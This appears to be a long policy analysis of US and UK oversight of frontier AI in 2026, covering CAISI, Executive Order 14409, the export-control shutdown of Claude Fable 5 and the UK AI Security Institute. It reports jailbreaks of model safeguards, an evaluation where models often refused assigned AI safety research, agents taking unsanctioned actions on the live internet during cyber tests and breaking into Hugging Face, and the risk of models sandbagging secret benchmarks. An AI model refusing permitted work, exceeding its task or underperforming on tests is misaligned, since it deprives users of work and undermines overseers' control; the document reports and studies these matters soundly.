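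CAISI also has to ask Congress for money each year, unlike the OCC, which is funded by fees. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund.

If the pathogen finding survives, CAISI can report it to the developer and seek what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". Transformer points out that nobody at the companies or in the federal government is legally obliged to heed the report. CAISI cannot issue an equivalent of a matter requiring attention, lower a rating or seek an enforcement order. Other officials in the Commerce Department have much stronger powers, and in June 2026 they used export controls against Mythos and Fable. The government could therefore suggest changes or force a shutdown, but like the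 early Comptrollers it had few options in between.

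## Executive Order 14409 and its unpublished testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the US government a second way to see models before release, alongside CAISI's agreements. It gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA) and only a consulting role to the Commerce Department. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it would weaken America's lead in AI. The earlier draft would have given officials up to 90 days with a model, and the signed order cut that to 30, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

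### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the testing provisions. It gave three departments 60 days to build a test and design a framework for using it: the Treasury, the Defense Department (called the Department of War in the order) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

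Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a classified "benchmarking process" to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold at which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The test might, for example, involve having a model find an unknown flaw in a program and use it to break in. The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from the classified process. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the clause.

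The order does not make clear who sets the threshold. The clause tells the departments to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult CISA and White House officials. The literal reading is that the director sets the threshold. IAPS, a think tank, reads it as meaning that the agencies set the threshold together and the director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) thinks the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. On every reading, the NSA helps set the threshold and nobody outside the executive branch has a vote.

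Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That release may come well before the public one. If a developer plans to give a model to power companies on 31 March and to everyone else in May, officials could have it from 1 March.

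The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, which is in line with the EU's code of practice.

The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and how the government may use the model, but leaves the details to the framework. The terms on use matter most for the NSA's independence as a tester, because they could allow or forbid the agency to use a model in its own operations. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests, and that storing the answers in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers.

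Developers and the government also choose the trusted partners together. A bank with early access could use a model to find and repair flaws in its systems before criminals had the same tool, and it would have an advantage over banks that had to wait. The order contains no criteria for choosing one bank over another, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that some companies could get preferential access to the best models.

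Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not limit officials' existing powers, and section 5 expressly preserves any authority that agencies have by law. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

### What an executive order can do to a company

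An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It can direct the NSA to build a test, but it can't require a private company to take the test unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in 1952, when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order. Executive Order 14409 cites no particular statute, and Congress would probably have to pass a new one to create a compulsory licence for AI models.

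A president can still pressure companies through powers that Congress has already granted, such as those over exports and government purchasing, and through publicity. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House openly called on Meta in June to submit its models for review. By August, Meta was attending a White House briefing on the framework. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements like this one to become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet once their competitors have joined.

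The order sets no consequence for a bad test result. If the NSA found that a model could break into hospital networks unaided, the order wouldn't require the agency to ask for a fix or the developer to delay the release. In an interview with CIO Dive, Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked whether the government would try to block such a model or insist that the developer reduce the risk. He also warned against using the order to punish companies for political reasons. Without a stated consequence, officials could ignore a serious finding about a favoured company and punish a rival for a lesser one.

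Nobody could use the order to challenge that in court, because under section 5 it creates no enforceable right against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked during a review would have to rely on its contract or other laws. The order also provides no new money, and a later president can revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

### A framework for invited readers

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August White House staff went through the finished version with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* then reported, citing three sources, that the administration did not intend to publish it.

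The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it doesn't require the framework to be published. The official did not claim that the framework was secret for security reasons, and told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That explains why the White House thinks it may withhold the framework, but not why it does so.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the briefing had agreed to the arrangement. It reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security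 risk". A group of officials from across the administration would run each review.

Developers were reportedly told to submit models as close to launch as possible. Testers would then see nearly the same product as customers, but developers would have little time to fix any problems the testers found. Late testing also misses harm that a model does during development. By August, AI agents in OpenAI's own security tests had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in an incident involving an unreleased model.

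The framework reportedly requires secure facilities and detailed logs of who uses a model during the review. It would also limit access by employees, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If so, a review would restrict internal use for up to a month, which might prevent some accidents but would give companies another reason not to take part.

The framework appears not to cover models with published weights. This is odd because nobody can recall such a model after release, though no voluntary American scheme would bring in many of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest ones. OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly urged the administration to cover highly capable models whether or not their weights are published, according to one source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government*. Both companies had a commercial interest in this, since they sell closed models that compete with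 free ones, but the safety argument is sound.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from the administration's talks with industry. They can't tell whether they may submit a model, and some fear that customers will prefer closed products that look government-approved. Being left out could also help them, because they would avoid the delay. In September, 28 groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, raised the complaint in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The groups argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture. They accept that the government may have good reason to withhold parts of the framework.

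On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked four agencies under FOIA for the document's text, the list of participants, the terms and the legal authority. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced that the group had sued them on 1 September. According to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), new models were already going through the review. The official's remark to Axios could help its case, because FOIA's exemption for national security covers only classified material. The agencies could still argue that parts of the framework reveal companies' commercial secrets.

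On 29 September Trump and leading technology executives signed a separate accord on voluntary safety standards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it included independent audits and protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't, and that Trump planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Outside audits could supply some of the checking the order lacks, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves".

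The accord did not settle what was in the framework. Two weeks later, in *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AISI.

### Someone to check the NSA

The NSA is a reasonable choice to test models' hacking ability. It employs people who break into well-defended systems for a living, and it can build tests from methods it couldn't show to a civilian agency. But no outside expert can check its work, and it may have its own uses for the capabilities it is testing.

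In October, FAS proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These centres do long-term technical work for a government sponsor, and FAS suggests four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They would act as intermediaries between the developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service before officials authorise it. FAS also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does.

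These centres don't depend on money from AI developers because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. That protects them from the companies' influence better than fees would. They would also give the NSA a second opinion from people with the necessary clearances and secure buildings.

The assessors would be much less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pick them and already has contracts with them. The NSA sponsors one of the four, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A centre that disagreed with the agency would therefore be disagreeing with a customer. This means the proposal would be better at catching honest mistakes than at protecting against pressure from above, unless someone outside the department could also read the assessors' original report.

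FAS concedes that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities. Time is the harder problem because, if the assessor and the NSA worked one after the other, each might get only two weeks, and a full attempt by experts to break a model can take longer. They could test in parallel, but then two teams would have access to the developer's secrets.

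Developers have their own objection to delay, since a company that waits a month loses sales to any competitor that doesn't and may be holding back a tool that would help defenders repair their software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That overstates the evidence, because a developer can still decline. But a company that expected trouble if it refused might treat the review as compulsory, with fewer protections than a licensing law would normally provide.

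### Secret tests and secret rules

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them, or to fail them and stay under the threshold. The questions might also reveal unrepaired software flaws that the NSA knows about. Criminals would know which models to try first if they saw even a bare list of those that crossed the threshold.

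Secrecy creates problems for developers as well as the public. Ropes & Gray notes that a company may not know in advance whether its model meets the threshold, and that outsiders won't get the usual chance to comment on the criteria. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, contrasts this with the EU's published criteria for classifying AI systems.

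The reasons for hiding test questions do not apply to the testing procedure. An attacker gains little from learning how long a review lasts, who can read the results or how a developer can dispute them. Bank regulators make roughly the same distinction between what they keep secret and what they publish.

| | Bank examination | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Public statutes | Public order; agencies have not explained what else they rely on |
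| Standard | Public rules and definitions of each rating | Classified tests and threshold |
| Procedure | Mostly public rules and manuals | Unpublished framework |
| Who takes part | Public lists of supervised banks | No official list |
| Result for one firm | Secret, except final enforcement orders | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

A small bank can read the same rules as a large one, and a bank with a poor rating can look up what the rating means before it appeals. Outsiders can also object before a rule takes effect, as some did when the OCC and FDIC narrowed the grounds for a matter requiring attention. Bank supervision is somewhat less open than this comparison suggests, since the FDIC also sent secret letters about cryptocurrency.

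Published rules also protect examiners from their superiors. If the framework were public and gave the NSA 30 days to test a model and report to its developer, outsiders could ask why a review had ended after five days. Under a private framework, an official could shorten the review, raise the threshold or exempt a favoured company, and the testers could not cite a public commitment the official had broken.

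## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control law to bar foreigners from two models that Anthropic had already released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days earlier, and its voluntary framework was still weeks from being ready. Anthropic responded by switching off both models worldwide, and Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first government intervention to lead to the suspension of general access to a model.

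### What testers knew before the launch

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its filters passed risky requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in their software.

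Government testers had access to Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AISI and private organisations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The company did not say how much of that work American officials did or what they found. Officials had paused CAISI's public reports on models, and CAISI has not provided this information either.

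Accounts also differ on whether the US government agreed to the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Both sources were anonymous, and neither account comes with a document that would settle the matter, such as a written record of what the testers concluded and who received it.

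The British result is better documented. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that during brief testing AISI had made progress towards a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past the safeguards on a wide range of tasks. An AISI official called the progress "substantial" in a public post the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Anthropic released the model anyway. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, but that it could make a bypass slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used it widely.

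### A letter at 5:21 on a Friday

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

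Officials contacted Anthropic on 12 June. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and took effect immediately. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

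Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS normally controls a technology by publishing a rule, but it can also write privately to one company to say it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person", a category that excludes US citizens and permanent residents. Under export-control law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore covered both a customer in Toronto and a French engineer at Anthropic's offices.

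Americans could legally have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Many people reach Claude through software their employer built or bought. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that export controls can apply to these indirect requests too, so knowing the nationality of its direct customers wouldn't have been enough. Anthropic could comply immediately only by cutting off everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that a ban on foreign staff could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

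### Was it an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

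The main difficulty is that people who use a model over the internet never receive it, but only send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

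The government's best reply may be that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not enough, because engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not treated as an export.

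The second ground also has a problem, because the military intelligence regulation applies only to particular countries, while Lutnick's restriction applied to every country, including American allies. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority plausible, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they believed the 2018 law required. They also asked who had tested the model, whether other models had the same ability, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. Kessler told the House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need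 to.

Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to the head of BIS, but here that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code also exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency in court. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

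Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued before Anthropic did. On 23 June it asked a federal court to cancel the order. It dropped the case after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court therefore did not decide whether access to a model is an export.

### "Recklessness" or a misunderstanding

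A senior administration official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem led to the controls. By the official's account, the company brushed off the first calls and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Several of Fox Business' sources said officials had also warned the company that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

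A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said the company's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Anthropic said it had never refused to fix anything. It called the order a "misunderstanding" and argued that no company could release a new model if the government held every developer to the same standard.

Most of the public technical evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found using Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other experts made similar points. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos,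 Fable* reported that the abilities in Amazon's report were, by all accounts, not cutting-edge. Fox Business' sources disagreed, saying that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked Mythos's full hacking abilities. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate.

The government had better grounds for its broader worry than for its concern about this one bypass. Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, so the safety of Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. AISI had made progress against those safeguards in a few days, and a hostile intelligence service would have had much longer. But this risk was a reason to examine the model more thoroughly before release, and officials had known about the planned launch.

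Other motives may have played a part. Officials were already angry with Anthropic for giving a South Korean telecommunications company access to an earlier Mythos model, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*. They believed the South Korean company had ties to China, and Anthropic later revoked its access. The NSA was also using Mythos in cyberattacks, according to a Financial Times report relayed in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but that is hard to rule out without written reasons.

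### The terms of return

Anthropic's staff met officials almost daily for the next two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of government-approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he could change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original restriction, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first.

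Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government, because Kessler pointed to CAISI when members of Congress asked him who had assessed the risk. If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had judged too weak to leave in use. CAISI may have reached that view only after the order, or may have had reservations that Anthropic left out. CAISI published no report of its own, so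 outsiders have only Anthropic's summary.

Lutnick attached conditions when the department lifted the controls. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for releasing Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. A dispute about one safeguard had therefore given the department a say in future models.

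Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advanced the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and to tell officials about serious new ways around those safeguards. It also promised to provide staff to work alongside the testers and a large amount of computing power for government tests and research. These resources would help an agency as small as CAISI, but testers who came to rely on a developer's computers would have more to lose by upsetting that developer.

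Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any approval requirement, so a developer reading both could reasonably wonder whether it needed approval.

### The request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI delayed the general release until July. The officials' concerns were reportedly similar to those about Fable 5.

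OpenAI complied, but it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. There is no public sign that OpenAI received an export-control letter like Anthropic's, but Anthropic's main product was still offline, so OpenAI could see what could happen if it refused.

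The administration also slowed down OpenAI, with which it was on better terms, and this weakens the theory that it acted only out of hostility to Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its general release and kept its existing products running, while Anthropic received an order after hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Without a published standard, it is impossible to tell whether the models, the companies' behaviour or their political standing explains the difference.

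### What "voluntary" means

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler what would make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. A developer that declines to submit a model must therefore consider that the department could restrict the model after release, when a shutdown would cost much more.

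Anthropic already knew how damaging a dispute with the government could be. In February 2026, after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The designation stopped the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later celebrated the export controls as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with the company, which made it harder to treat the two disputes as separate.

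Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's action. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. The government may therefore be able to punish a company lawfully under one statute for conduct that a court has protected under another.

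The Supreme Court dealt with pressure from a regulator in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade companies, but they may not threaten to use their powers in order to punish or suppress speech. To tell persuasion from threats, courts look at the official's wording and authority, whether the listener understood the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

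Kessler's answer to Bera has some of these features, because he controls export licences and he mentioned what might happen to companies that did not take part. But *Vullo* protects speech and does not forbid every kind of pressure. A developer could rely on it if officials restricted a model because the company's executives had criticised the president, but would have a much weaker case if officials had asked for a delay because they feared cyberattacks. A developer that won the argument might still gain little. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from the NRA's claim for damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

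### How a bank regulator acts in an emergency

A bank regulator can also act within hours. Under section 1818(c) of title 12, it can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order that binds a bank before any hearing, but Congress attached conditions to this power that Anthropic would have found useful.

| | Temporary order against a bank | Letter to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main grounds | Conduct likely to cause insolvency, drain assets, weaken the bank or harm depositors before the hearing process ends | Emerging technology essential to national security; risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
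| Written reasons | A notice of charges stating the facts | Legal grounds, but few details of the concern |
| When it takes effect | On delivery | On delivery |
| Court review | The bank can ask a federal district court to suspend the order within ten days | No special procedure |
| Next step | A hearing on the charges, normally within 60 days | Negotiation, with no deadline |

The bank regulator can act without waiting for a judge, so these protections don't slow its first response. The bank has ten days to go to court. That deadline doesn't apply to the judge's decision, but judges can act quickly on such requests. A similar procedure for AI would have made the Commerce Department write down which ability worried it and why weaker models with the same ability could stay on sale. It would also have made Anthropic answer, on the record, the charge that it had refused to fix the problem. A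 judge could have read any classified evidence in private.

A temporary order can also be narrower than a shutdown. A regulator can order a bank to stop one kind of lending without closing its branches. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) criticizes the US government for lacking a comparable set of proportionate remedies for AI. In this case, officials could have ordered Anthropic to block the reported method by a fixed date, had CAISI retest the model, and kept the power to suspend it if it failed. They eventually accepted a similar solution, after hospitals, companies and many network defenders had been without the model for 18 days.

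## The UK AI Security Institute: access without a statute

AISI had no power to stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5, even after making progress against the model's safeguards. It also had no right to see the model before release, because no British statute requires developers to share their models. Developers give AISI early access voluntarily, and in September 2026 a request from the White House apparently led one developer to change its mind about doing so.

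### Inside a government department

AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is a division of a ministry with no separate legal existence, so ministers can change its duties, budget or leaders without passing a law. No statute bars ministers from intervening in its findings the way US law bars the Treasury Secretary from intervening in the OCC's cases. It is also unclear which minister AISI now answers to. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to a Commons committee in September from the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, but AISI's website still placed it in DSIT in late November.

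AISI can also reach the prime minister directly. On 29 November its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) records that Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day. He had it published that afternoon. But the warning supported an announcement he was making at the same hearing, so his response is weak evidence of how ministers would treat a finding they didn't want.

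The Associated Press's comparison with CAISI implies that AISI has about $80 million a year. The November Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) doesn't give AISI's share. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its own updates. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay.

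### What the developers promised

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. AISI had begun such tests by February 2024. The agreement was a political promise with no penalty for breaking it. DSIT has since signed separate memorandums of understanding with three developers.

Unlike CAISI's agreements, these memoranda are public. The first was DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in which the two sides say they will continue their joint research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI. Anthropic doesn't promise to hand over any model. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July.

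Google DeepMind made the strongest commitment. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), it will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The memorandum lasts 36 months. It doesn't specify how long before release AISI will get a model, whether the safeguards will be off, or whether testers may read the company's internal results. Although Google DeepMind is based in London, the party to the memorandum is Google LLC of California.

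All three memoranda are voluntary and "not legally binding"; DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* describes OpenAI's that way. A developer could therefore stop cooperating at any time without breaching its memorandum. The memoranda allow separate binding agreements, which might cover matters such as confidentiality, but the government hasn't published any.

Most of the Google DeepMind memorandum concerns other business. The company will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. Officials already use an OpenAI model to sort responses to public consultations. The same department thus wants developers' products, their investment and their unreleased models, and an awkward finding from AISI could complicate all three. The memorandum states that taking part won't help or harm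 the company in competitions for government contracts. That protects rival suppliers, but it doesn't protect AISI's testers if their minister is reluctant to upset a partner.

### Testing and publishing in 2026

AISI has nonetheless published a good deal that its partners would not have chosen to publicize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would secretly undermine AI safety research. The team set up four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, as coding assistants inside an AI company and gave them safety research to do. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the Opus snapshot and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often refused to do the work.

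Refusals are less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see them and give the job to someone else. They also make the finding of no sabotage less reassuring, since a model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it.

AISI's cyber results were more alarming. For *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), testers gave an early Mythos model hacking puzzles like those o1 had faced in 2024. It solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The testers also simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

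Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could sometimes take over such a network unaided, but they are a poor estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. A real company might have staff watching for intruders, which would make the attack harder, but AISI has also found that agents do better when testers allow them more computing power. Within about a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks.

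AISI keeps testing models after launch, and agents took action against real people during cyber tests at that stage. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, testers ran one challenge 122 times on 28 July, using versions of several models that ordinary customers could not buy. In ten runs, agents went beyond the task on the live internet. Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards switched off, took most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43.

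AISI disclosed the incident a week later. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on the same day. Both had reasons to present the incident favourably, because AISI had left internet access on and Anthropic had built the model. Outsiders can compare the two accounts, which they can't do for most of CAISI's work.

The effect of AISI's findings on products is harder to trace. Developers fixed some of the security flaws it reported in 2025, but the filter Anthropic later added to Fable 5 targeted the method Amazon had reported.

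AISI doesn't claim a say in releases. In 2025 it said its voluntary work on safeguards was meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers make their systems more secure. It describes itself on its website as a research organisation. It can tell a company that a safeguard is weak and publish the finding afterwards, but the company decides whether to delay the release.

### The White House asks to go first

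In early September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without letting AISI test it. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. The company said it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

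Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Burnham had met President Trump in New York two days before the story appeared.

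An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared new models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested Fable 5 before its launch in June, so either the policy was newer than that or it had previously allowed British testing before release once the Americans had started theirs.

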